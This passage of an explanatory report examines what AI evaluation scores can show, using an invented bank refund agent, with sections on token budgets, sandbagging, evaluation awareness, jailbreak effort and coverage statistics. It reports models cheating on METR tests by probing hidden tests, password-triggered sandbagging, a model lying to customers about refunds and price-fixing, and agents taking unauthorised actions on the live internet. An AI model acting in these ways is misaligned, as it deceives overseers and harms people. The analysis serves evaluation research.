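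Fine-tuning, or further training, is the only method that changes the weights, so the tuned copy has a different hash from the released files. But anyone who has those files can repeat the training, so the tuned copy's abilities are evidence of what people could get out of the original. A record that covers only the original, under hash H, omits this evidence.

Staff time is the hardest part of the effort to see from outside. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how its staff first try a model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run each real task six times, about 1,000 runs in all, and check whether the model cheated or ran out of tokens. The runs could in theory finish in a day, but the process usually takes at least one or two weeks. A hurried tester who skipped the checks could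 sign a lower score for the same model, even with the same scaffold and budget.

### The compute experiments at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), known as the AI Safety Institute until 2025, has published the most detailed measurements of how scores change with token budgets. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. Each model had ten runs per task, five with feedback on whether its answers were correct and five without. All the models used the same simple scaffold.

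A run could use 5 to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. When a session grew too long, the model summarised the older part and continued. It could submit up to 999 answers, and on most benchmarks the run counted as a success if any was right. McFadyen and colleagues compared the final results with the same runs' results at the point where published tests typically stop.

| Benchmark | Typical limit, in tokens | Limit in the experiment | Average gain, in points |
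|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench Hard (clinical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The mathematics figure is shaky, because it comes from only 12 problems and has an error margin almost as large as the gain.

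According to AISI's summary of the research, *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25 percent. The paper doesn't contain this figure, and the summary doesn't specify whether it means percent or percentage points. It can still be consistent with the much smaller gains in the table, because those start from 7.3 and 16 million tokens, when the models had already made most of their progress. A developer that stopped its test at 1 million tokens could sign an accurate score far below what the same model reaches at 10 million.

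The study also used earlier AISI tests of hacking ability, which bring the total to 12 models. Ten models attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks with up to 50 million tokens per run. Around 8 percent of the tasks in AISI's cyber suite were solved only at budgets of 10 million tokens or more. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier post on work with the security company Irregular, reports the same share for the increase from 10 to 50 million tokens. At the 50-million limit, a run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so many attackers could afford it.

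Small token budgets cut off the longest tasks first. AISI found that, at least in hacking and programming, the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. Its simulated attack on a company network, called The Last Ones, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Larger budgets also raise a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that the model completes with a stated probability. For the best models on AISI's hacking tasks, the horizon at 80 percent success rose from about 2 hours to 14 hours when the budget went from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens.

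HealthBench was the benchmark where a bigger token budget didn't help. All six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI thinks extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying out an attack, and helps little where it gets no useful feedback.

More attempts did help on HealthBench, however. McFadyen and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it scored above the median. The success rate rose by about 14 points when they took the best of several answers instead of the first. Models often gave a good answer and then made it worse. A patient who asks one question can't use the marking scheme to pick the best of several replies, so the higher rate is a poor guide to the answer he would get.

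Other researchers have found similar variation between tasks. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), larger budgets raised scores on Cybench, a benchmark for attacking computer systems, but brought no meaningful improvement on a benchmark for investigating attacks. When METR raised Claude Opus 4.5's token budget in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, the model's time horizon barely changed. McFadyen and colleagues used one plain scaffold and describe their results as a conservative lower bound on what extra compute can achieve. Readers can't tell from a single score whether the budget was large enough, but testers can check by raising the budget and seeing whether the score rises.

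### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows that scoring rules can matter more than budgets. METR scores models by their time horizon at 50 percent success. It found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, the model hid code in its trial submissions to learn what the secret tests contained. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

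| How METR counts a cheating attempt | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its standard method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. The first figure counts cheating on a task as being unable to do it, although the model might have solved the task honestly if cheating had been impossible. The third counts stealing the answer as doing the work, and it is far above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR considers its measurements unreliable. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which is why the interval for 71 hours reaches 11,400.

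All three numbers also depend on which attempts METR recognised as cheating and on the wording of the prompts, which METR believes can affect how often a model cheats.

Either figure could go into a measurement attestation, and each would be true under its own scoring rule. A reader given only the 11.3-hour figure would think the model fairly ordinary. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares that result to Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. With only the 270-hour figure, a reader might conclude that the model could do nearly seven weeks of full-time work. Neither reader would learn that the model had cheated at a record rate, which could be the evaluation's most useful finding for a bank considering a refund agent.

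METR did assess the risk, and judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, neither of which an attested time horizon would have included.

### Who gains from leaving out the settings

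Developers usually want a low score on a test for dangerous abilities because it may let them release a model sooner or with fewer safeguards. Weak elicitation helps them get one. On tests of useful abilities they want a high score, so they have a reason to use the best scaffold, a large budget and many attempts. A developer could test the same model both ways and sign two accurate records, one suggesting that the model can do little harm and the other that it can do almost any job. If the records left out the settings, a buyer couldn't tell that the developer had put far more effort into the second test.

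Too little effort can lower a score without anyone intending it. An outside tester with two weeks and a small budget may also get low scores for dangerous abilities, and its lack of a commercial motive doesn't make those scores more accurate.

The launch of Astra shows how easily people repeat a well-elicited score without its test settings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presented the 99.9 percent as the most that ARC-AGI-3 could measure. News reports compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the standard scaffold instead. TNW later acknowledged that its launch coverage had made the same comparison without mentioning the difference.

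OpenAI has a reasonable case for using the better scaffold. Its developer interface can preserve reasoning between requests, so a test that discards that reasoning may understate the performance customers get. The comparison was misleading because the two models were tested in different scaffolds, but Astra's score alone might still be a fair guide to what a customer can achieve with the right settings.

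The launch page also advertises a score of 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting weaknesses in software. This score gives security firms a reason to buy the model and regulators a reason to worry. A developer that sells hacking ability to defenders has a motive to bring out the model's full hacking ability in tests, so scores for dangerous abilities aren't necessarily too low.

The bank needs strong elicitation when testing for behavior the model should avoid, and realistic elicitation when testing how well it does its intended tasks. If the developer also advertised a customer-support score based on the best of ten replies, the bank would have to give that score less weight, because its agent gets only one attempt at each refund.

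### Models that underperform on purpose

More effort normally reveals more ability, but a model might also conceal what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. A dishonest developer could train a model to do badly on tests for dangerous abilities. Clumsy attempts to remove an ability might have a similar effect if they only hide it. Some evidence from artificial scenarios also suggests that models can underperform strategically without being trained to.

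*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators could catch models that underperform on purpose. One team prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, which did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a trigger such as a password. The other three were harmless but had odd habits meant to confuse the investigators. A second team had to tell them apart. It spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It identified one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly labelled all three harmless models as sandbaggers. After another 80 person-hours, in which it could also train the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

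Removing the underperformance was easier than detecting it. Training on a single correct answer to a question from the test restored full performance in the sandbagging models. It also improved some of the harmless models, so a jump in the score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. That matters less for a test of dangerous abilities, because the testers want to know how capable the model can become, whatever the reason for its first low score.

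However, the training worked only with examples from the task on which the model was underperforming, and testers may not have a correct example of a task that nobody should do. Taylor and colleagues also warn that models locked with a password may be easier to unlock than models that hide their abilities for reasons of their own.

Newer work has found ways to restore performance without training. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, shifted the internal activity of 11 password-locked models along one direction, towards the level found in an honest reference. This recovered 94 to 101 percent of the lost performance, and two to five pairs of examples were enough to find the direction. But the direction depended on whether prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning had caused the underperformance, and an evaluator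 of an unfamiliar model may not know the cause.

Deliberate underperformance is still hard to detect from answers alone. Psychologists who suspect that a patient is faking memory loss sometimes use a multiple-choice test. Someone who knows nothing will score at chance, so a score well below chance suggests that the person recognises the right answers and avoids them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this on small language models told to do badly. The models tended to favour certain positions in the list of options rather than avoid the right answers. A follow-up study, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), examined this pattern as a possible warning sign, but cautioned that a sophisticated enough model could imitate the answers of a weaker one.

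All these experiments used models that researchers had made to underperform, so they can't show how often ordinary models do so. But they expose a weakness in signed scores. A password-locked model has the same hash whether or not the password is used, so a developer that knew the password could leave it out of the test, get a low score and sign an accurate record.

### Matching the effort to a threat

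Testing cannot find a model's true maximum, because someone may later invent a better scaffold. Failed attempts therefore cannot support a safety claim unless the claim assumes limits on the attacker.

Safety claims rarely need to cover every conceivable attacker, though. If the threat model describes a lone fraudster with $1,000 and a month of free time, testers need only cover what he could plausibly try. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company policy that bases the resources for elicitation on those available to the actors in its threat models. The assessment gives the policy 75 percent on this point and recommends more detail about those resources. Without that detail, nobody can check whether the testers tried as hard as the attacker would.

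Goemans and colleagues describe state-of-the-art elicitation as the most demanding standard a developer could meet. A developer that falls short of it needs the margin they recommend between its threshold and the dangerous level. The AISI results give some idea of how large that margin might need to be. It would have to be much wider on hacking tasks, where scores rise steadily with every doubling of the budget, than on HealthBench.

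Testers can show this dependence by publishing a curve in place of a single score. For a set of N runs, McFadyen and colleagues calculate the score at a budget of t tokens as

S(t) = (1/N) Σ sᵢ · 1[κᵢ ≤ t]

Here sᵢ is the final score of run i, and κᵢ is the number of tokens the run had used when it first reached that score. The last factor is 1 if the run got there within t tokens and 0 otherwise. One set of long runs therefore also gives scores for all the smaller budgets. These scores are approximate, because an agent may work differently when told it has few tokens.

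The end of the curve also shows whether the testers stopped too early. McFadyen and colleagues estimate the remaining growth from the last doubling of the budget:

g = (S(cap) − S(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2

If a model scored 60 percent at 25 million tokens and 63 percent at 50 million, g would be about 10 points for each tenfold increase in the budget. McFadyen and colleagues call growth weak when g is below 1. On the capture-the-flag tasks, g was still above 1 for all ten models at 50 million tokens, so even tests with these large budgets produced lower bounds.

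A curve lets readers with different worries use the same test. The left end shows what attackers with little money could do, and the right end shows what criminal groups or governments could do. As tokens get cheaper, an attacker with a fixed budget moves to the right, so a result that was reassuring about a lone fraudster in June may not be by the following spring. The curve still describes only one scaffold and one set of prompts, and a better scaffold could raise scores at every budget, as it did for Astra. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim without its elicitation conditions is only a claim about a testing configuration. That limit also applies to a curve, although a curve covers more configurations than a single score.

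The invented developer could repeat each request and plot the number that drew a harmful answer against the number of attempts. Suppose 0 of the 500 requests drew a harmful answer on the first attempt, 3 did so within 10 attempts and 21 within 100. The signed score of zero would still be accurate for first attempts. A bank that blocks senders after ten messages would use the result for 10 attempts, but only for threats that resemble the 500 requests.

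## How much of a model's real use can a test cover?

Repeating the same 500 requests shows how the model handles those requests, but not how it will handle the emails that the bank's customers write. Test coverage is how much of the range of real inputs and situations a test represents. Nobody can test every possible email, so the bank has to use a sample to judge how the model will handle the ones it receives.

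### What 500 harmless answers rule out

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to a fraction p of all requests of some kind, and a tester sends it n of these requests, chosen at random. The probability that all n answers are harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a clean result would be unlikely, so a tester who gets one can rule out large values of p. By convention, statisticians rule out the values that would give a clean result less than 5 percent of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate:

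p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound | Failures not excluded in 100,000 similar requests |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 11,300 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 600 |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 60 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 0.1 |

The invented developer's score of zero is therefore compatible with about 600 harmful answers per 100,000 similar requests. One harmful answer among the 500 would have raised the bound only to about 0.95 percent, so a perfect score and a nearly perfect one differ less than they appear to.

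The bank claimed that fewer than 1 email in 100,000 would lead to a wrongful refund. To support that by testing alone, the bank would need about 300,000 emails in a row without a wrongful refund. The developer's test is 600 times too small, and its requests weren't about refunds.

The bound is a worst case, and the true rate may be far lower. It is also a rate per harmful request, not per email. If only 1 in 1,000 of the bank's emails asked for something harmful, a failure rate of 0.6 percent on those would mean 6 harmful answers in a million emails. The bank needs to know how often such requests arrive to do this calculation.

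The formula assumes that the trials are independent, so that each one adds new information, and that the tester draws them from the same population of requests the model will receive in use.

### Five hundred requests from 25 templates

Test writers often turn a few ideas into a large test by changing the details. The developer might have written 25 templates and made 20 variants of each by swapping in different chemicals or cities. If the model treats all 20 variants of a template alike, the other 19 add no information after the first. The test then has 25 independent trials, and the upper bound is about 11 percent instead of 0.6 percent.

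Variants usually agree only partly. Survey statisticians have a rule of thumb for such cases:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of variants per template, and ρ measures how closely their results agree, from 0 for independent variants to 1 for identical ones. With ρ = 0.2, the 500 requests provide as much information as about 104 independent ones, which gives a bound of 2.8 percent.

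A score of zero can't help the bank estimate ρ, because every variant of every template gave the same result. To find out how many independent trials it has, the bank has to learn how the developer wrote the requests.

### Requests that the test leaves out

More trials don't help if they come from the wrong population. Suppose a tenth of the bank's customer emails are in Spanish and the agent mishandles 5 percent of them. That is 500 failures per 100,000 emails overall. The developer could test the agent on three million English emails without seeing any of these failures. The formula would then give a bound of one failure per million emails, although the true rate would be 5,000 times higher.

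Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, found a gap like this in a small experiment. Gaikwad machine-translated 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, and sent every version, including the English, to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The reported results leave out 25 requests for copyrighted text, because the model could recite English song lyrics but couldn't write fluent Yoruba ones, so its failure to comply in Yoruba would have looked like good behaviour. On the other 75 requests, the model gave no unsafe answers in English, but 35 of its 375 answers to the translations (9.3 percent) were unsafe.

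According to Gaikwad, a difference this large would have a probability of 0.0013 if the true rates were equal. That figure treats the 375 prompts as independent, although they are 75 requests in five translations each. Comparing English with one other language at a time avoids this problem and gives probabilities between about 0.003 and 0.03, so chance is still an unlikely explanation.

The study also tested only one small model, and a small classifier program judged the answers without a native speaker checking them. Gaikwad calls it an existence proof, which is fair. It is good evidence that a model can score zero in English and still fail in other languages, but not of how often this happens or why.

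Gaikwad compares AI testing to an episode in banking. Cryptographers had long judged security systems by their mathematics, which was sound. In 1993 the security researcher Ross Anderson surveyed fraud at cash machines and found that criminals exploited faulty implementations, deployment mistakes and careless human procedures, which the cryptographers had not examined. Almost none of the fraud came from breaking the mathematics.

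Tools can create a similar gap. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a small pilot test in which the model could operate a simulated computer with a word processor and a spreadsheet program. The testers found kinds of misuse that were absent or much rarer in text conversations. In one spreadsheet, the model wrote detailed instructions for making mustard gas. Anthropic concluded that its standard alignment training is probably less effective in this setting. The invented developer tested its model without tools, but the bank's agent needs them to issue refunds.

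### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

Aircraft engineers ran into the limits of testing decades ago. Critical systems on airliners are supposed to fail less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked whether anyone could demonstrate this for software before putting it into use. They considered a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing, and an observer who knew nothing about its failure rate beforehand. For this observer, the probability that the program will run for another t hours without failing is

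R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run without failure for 1,000 hours has only an even chance of running without failure for the next 1,000. An even chance of a billion hours without failure would require a billion hours of testing, or about 114,000 years. By much the same reasoning, a model that has given 500 harmless answers has a roughly even chance that its next 500 will all be harmless.

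An observer who already has good reasons to trust the program can claim more. But Littlewood and Strigini showed that if the test is much shorter than the period in question, nearly all of the confidence comes from those prior reasons. For example, someone who expects a million hours without failure after a 1,000-hour test must have more or less expected that before the test.

Sometimes such reasons exist. A programmer can check the bank's limit of $200 per refund by reading the code that enforces it, so the bank can be confident about the maximum loss per refund without testing the model. Nobody can yet read a model's weights in this way.

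Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion in the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A tester with one copy would wait more than a million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

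They did find an exception. If a system receives an input only once a month in use, but each input takes a tenth of a second to test, testers can cover the required number of cases in 16 days. A refund agent is more like this system than like a flight computer, because a bank can run thousands of copies at once on stored emails.

However, as Butler and Finelli pointed out, somebody also has to decide whether each answer is correct. If an employee needed one minute to check each refund decision, 300,000 decisions would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. A program could check them faster but would make mistakes. If it missed half of the wrongful refunds, the true upper bound would be twice as high. If it also raised a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 correct decisions, staff would have to check about 300 false alarms to find the three wrongful refunds that the bank's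 limit allows.

Looking back after almost 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that faster, cheaper computers had made very long tests feasible. They thought this made other doubts more important, such as whether the test software and the judge of correctness could be trusted. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit to what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence its owner has the resources to collect.

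Fixing each fault as it appears brings diminishing returns. In the 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini analysed failures from the testing of a command-and-control system whose developers removed faults as they found them. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure less than quadrupled. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and those that remain seldom cause failures and are hard to find. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so a developer who retrains a model after a harmful answer can't simply count the earlier harmless answers towards the retrained model's record.

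### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

A test that records only "harmful" or "harmless" doesn't measure how likely a request is to produce a harmful answer. Two requests may both get harmless answers the first time, although one would produce a harmful answer once in 50 attempts and the other once in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this likelihood the request's elicitation probability. Testers can estimate it by sending the same request many times. If they can see the probabilities the model assigns to each word, they can also calculate how likely the model is to write a particular harmful text.

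Large-scale use will include a few requests with unusually high elicitation probabilities, and these cause much of the risk. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probabilities grow as the number of requests increases. The logarithm of the probability shrinks in magnitude by about the same factor with each tenfold increase in requests.

For example, suppose that in an invented test of 1,000 requests, the riskiest 1 percent have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴ and the riskiest 0.1 percent have one of at least 10⁻³. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent shrinks by a quarter, from 4 to 3, when the group becomes ten times smaller. At the same rate, two more tenfold steps shrink it to 2.25 and then to about 1.69. The testers should therefore expect one request in 100,000 to have a probability of about 10^(−1.69), or 2 percent, which is 20 times the level they saw for the riskiest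 0.1 percent. The actual method fits a line to the ten highest values in the test.

Jones and colleagues tested this with requests for instructions on making dangerous chemicals and biological substances, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, each before and after safety training. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, the method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical model. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence.

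A factor of ten is a wide margin, but predicting behaviour on 90,000 requests this well from 900 still improves on the simple bound. The method makes small samples less of a problem, but it assumes that the test requests and the real ones come from the same source. That was true in the experiment because another model wrote both. It also assumes that attackers don't adapt to the model's answers. Because a forecast relies on ten values, it can change a lot with the choice of test requests.

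The hypothetical developer couldn't use the method on its existing results, because it had sent each request once and recorded 500 zeros, which left nothing to extrapolate from.

### Whether a safety benchmark measures safety

The statistics so far are based on the assumption that the test counts the right kind of failure. Psychologists call a test construct-valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A mathematics exam that bans calculators, for instance, tends to use easy numbers, so a model's score on it may not predict how the model handles larger ones.

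In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks. Most of the benchmark articles defined what they were measuring, but 47.8 percent of the definitions were contested, commonly those of alignment concepts such as "harmlessness". Only 17.1 percent of the benchmarks used any random sampling, which the upper bound requires, and only 16.0 percent came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results. Fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks, and 53.4 percent of the articles presented evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

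The review used keyword searches to find articles from six academic conferences up to 2024, so it leaves out newer benchmarks and those that companies keep private. Many of the questions also required judgement, and when two reviewers coded the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but random sampling would still be rare if the true figure were twice as high.

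*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared dozens of chat models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities and the amount of computing used to train them. Many of the safety scores correlated strongly with both. A developer could therefore raise such a score by training a larger model, without any specific work on safety, and then advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues also cautioned that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, since a badly designed test may not correlate with anything.

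The models in that study are now old, but Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found related problems in newer data. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety, and ranked the models on each. If two benchmarks both measure bias, a model that ranks high on one should also rank high on the other. But the rankings often agreed only weakly for safety benchmarks with the same stated subject.

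One of the benchmarks Desai and colleagues examined was BBQ, which tests for bias with questions about people from different social groups. The models' rankings by accuracy on BBQ matched their rankings on reasoning benchmarks more closely than their rankings on other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that recent commercial model releases report.

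Weak agreement between two bias benchmarks doesn't prove that either is invalid, because they may define bias differently and both definitions may be reasonable. The study also used only benchmarks with single questions and automatic scoring. But a buyer who reads that a model passed a "bias test" needs to know which one, because the same model might do badly on another.

The developer could call its 500 requests a safety test too, although they don't measure wrongful refunds. An agent that refused every request, including honest customers' refund requests, would score perfectly on that test but be useless to the bank.

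### Models that recognise a test

Even a representative sample of emails can mislead if the model recognizes that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". A larger sample doesn't fix the problem, because the model's harmless answers in the test may depend on something that is missing from real conversations.

In January 2026, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour, received two early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. In preliminary testing it found no serious misbehaviour, but the model often remarked that it might be in a test. In a summary it co-wrote for the system card, Apollo said it didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would have taken a long time to develop. It therefore gave no formal assessment and said its testing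 should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

AISI spent three working days testing whether an early version of the same model would sabotage AI safety research, and found no sabotage. The model rarely mentioned being tested during these tests, but when asked, it was better than its predecessors at telling tests from real use. These findings come from AISI's summary in the same system card.

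| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being tested without a prompt | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picked out the test from two conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognised a single conversation as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

A low rate of mentions is therefore weak evidence that a model mistakes a test for real use. Anthropic also reported high rates of evaluation awareness that the model did not put into words. The contrast between AISI's 2.3 percent and the frequent mentions Apollo saw suggests that the rate of mentions depends heavily on the scenario.

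AISI and Apollo both looked for serious misbehaviour and found none. AISI reported this as a result with stated limits, while Apollo declined to draw any conclusion from it. A signed record containing only "0 instances found" would be accurate for either, but a reader couldn't tell which it described.

Testers can reduce the problem by making tests more realistic. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, describe how AISI built its sabotage tests and tried them on four earlier models. In each test, the model being tested acted as a research assistant inside an AI company, while another model played the user and supplied the tool results. The tasks gave the tested model chances to do poor work on purpose, for example when the research would make a future model less inclined to protect itself. A grading program flagged a few cases as sabotage, but people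 who read a sample of them found only false alarms.

To check how realistic the set-up was, Souly and colleagues ran it on ordinary programming tasks taken from AISI's own use of Claude Code. The models could barely distinguish the simulated sessions from the real ones, and the best model was right 62 percent of the time. The models spotted the sabotage tests much more easily, often because of the high stakes and sensitive subjects. Souly and colleagues think some of this may be unavoidable, because a situation that rarely comes up in ordinary work is good reason to suspect a test.

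They state four limits to their results:

- A model might sabotage research only when it was very confident that nobody would catch it, or only after some other trigger.
- The tests covered a small set of research tasks.
- The models' ability to recognise the sabotage tests makes good behaviour in them harder to interpret.
- The tests looked only at sabotage of safety research, and models could cause harm in other ways.

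Realistic tests are easier to build for an agent that handles ordinary emails. The bank could run the agent on past emails, with copies of the real account records, and compare its decisions with those that employees made at the time. The emails would be a sample from real use and would give the model few signs that it was in a test. The test would not cover fraudsters who invent new tricks in response to the agent's answers.

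Another part of the Opus 4.6 system card has a result closer to the bank's worries than the sabotage tests are. Andon Labs measured how well the model could run a simulated vending-machine business. In one case, the model told a customer she would get a $3.50 refund, then considered not paying it because every dollar counted. Andon reported that the model lied to customers about refunds and tried to fix prices with competitors. Its instructions were to do what it took to maximise profits, and Anthropic is unsure how much that wording contributed. The model may also have treated the business as a game and behaved worse than it would with real customers, since evaluation awareness can distort results in either direction. A bank that told its agent to keep refund costs as low as possible would still learn more from this test than from 500 refusals.

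## Which attackers, safeguards and model versions does a result apply to?

Most people in the bank's archive of past emails wrote once and waited for an answer. A fraudster chooses what to send, watches what happens and tries again, so in an afternoon he may find a failure that ordinary customers would hardly ever trigger. What a test result shows therefore depends on who is using the model and on whether the bank runs the same system that was tested. The bank may run the model without the developer's filter or change its weights.

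### One score under four threat models

The invented developer's score of 0 harmful answers to 500 requests supports different conclusions depending on who or what might cause the harm.

| Source of harm | What the score contributes | What a more relevant test would do |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary user who asks once | An upper bound of 0.6 percent for similar requests | Use a sample of real emails |
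| A persistent attacker who picks inputs and repeats them | Little, because the testers sent each request once | Let skilled people attack the bank's agent for weeks |
| Someone who holds the weights | Almost nothing, because the filter was running | Remove the safeguards and train the model further |
| The model acting on its own | Almost nothing, because every request asked for harm | Give the agent ordinary work and record what it does without permission |

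Suppose each fraudulent email has a 0.6 percent chance of success. The developer didn't measure this rate, but it illustrates how much repetition matters. Someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 1 − 0.994¹⁰⁰, or about 45 percent, chance of succeeding at least once. With 500 attempts, the chance is about 95 percent.

This is the same 95 percent that defines the upper bound. So a clean test, however long, can't rule out an attacker who would almost always succeed with as many attempts as the testers made.

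The bank can also work backwards from the risk it will accept. If an attacker has k attempts and the bank wants his chance of any success to stay below s, the failure rate per attempt must satisfy

p ≤ 1 − (1 − s)^(1/k) ≈ s/k

To limit an attacker's overall chance of success to 1 percent over 100 attempts, the chance of success per attempt, p, has to be about 0.01 percent. Showing this by testing alone takes about 30,000 trials without a successful attack. If the attacker gets ten times as many attempts, the test needs ten times as many trials.

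Real attempts are rarely independent. If 0.6 percent of wordings work every time and the rest never do, sending one email 100 times is no better than sending it once, but 100 different wordings have a 45 percent chance of including at least one that works. Attackers also learn from replies. If the agent replies that a receipt is missing, the next email will include a forged one, and the probability rises above 45 percent.

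If the bank blocks senders after ten messages, each sender's chance of success falls to about 6 percent. An attacker who uses ten email addresses is back to a 45 percent chance.

Someone who has downloaded the weights can get around the limit on messages. He can't alter the bank's copy of the model, but he can try a million emails on his own copy and send the bank only the best one. He would have to guess the bank's instructions and tools, so an email that works on his copy may still fail at the bank.

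The last threat in the table doesn't need an attacker. AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models and later found that in 10 runs an agent had taken unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions AISI counted, and the other 2 involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its misuse filters disabled. AISI had not asked for any of these actions, so a test of whether models refuse harmful requests would have been a poor way to predict them. The rate of about 8 percent of runs applies to one hacking task and can't be transferred to refunds. But the bank's agent could also exceed its instructions, for instance by paying doubtful claims because it has been told to close complaints quickly.

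### How much work it takes to defeat the safeguards

When an attacker is persistent, the work needed to get past the safeguards is often more informative than a failure rate. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* contains such measurements from two years of testing, on models released up to October 2025. AISI's testers posed as attackers and, in every system they tested, found a universal jailbreak, which is a way around the safeguards that works for many different harmful requests. The answers they obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

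The effort needed still differed greatly. AISI measured how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse requests in two leading systems released six months apart. The first took 10 minutes and the second took more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer to develop an attack like the one on the second system.

The bank shouldn't expect the same protection against fraud. Biological misuse is one of the best-defended subjects, and AISI usually found safeguards on other subjects much easier to get around. Some recent systems resisted experts for many hours, while others failed against basic, widely available attacks. More capable models weren't reliably better protected. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability explained less than 10 percent of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). AISI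 attributes most of the variation to how much work companies put into their defences.

The 40-fold difference also comes from one comparison, so it doesn't show how much the time would vary with another expert or on another day. Expert hours may soon be a poor measure of how hard an attack is, because in February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems.

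A developer could sign a measurement, such as "An expert team needed seven hours to get past our safeguards." The statement "Attackers cannot get past our safeguards" is a safety claim, and it would have been false for every system in AISI's report.

### What the hash leaves out

A company that offers a model as a service runs other software around it and has people monitor how customers use it. H covers only the weights, so each of the following can change while H stays the same.

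| Part | Role in the bank's agent | A change that H would not reveal |
|---|---|---|
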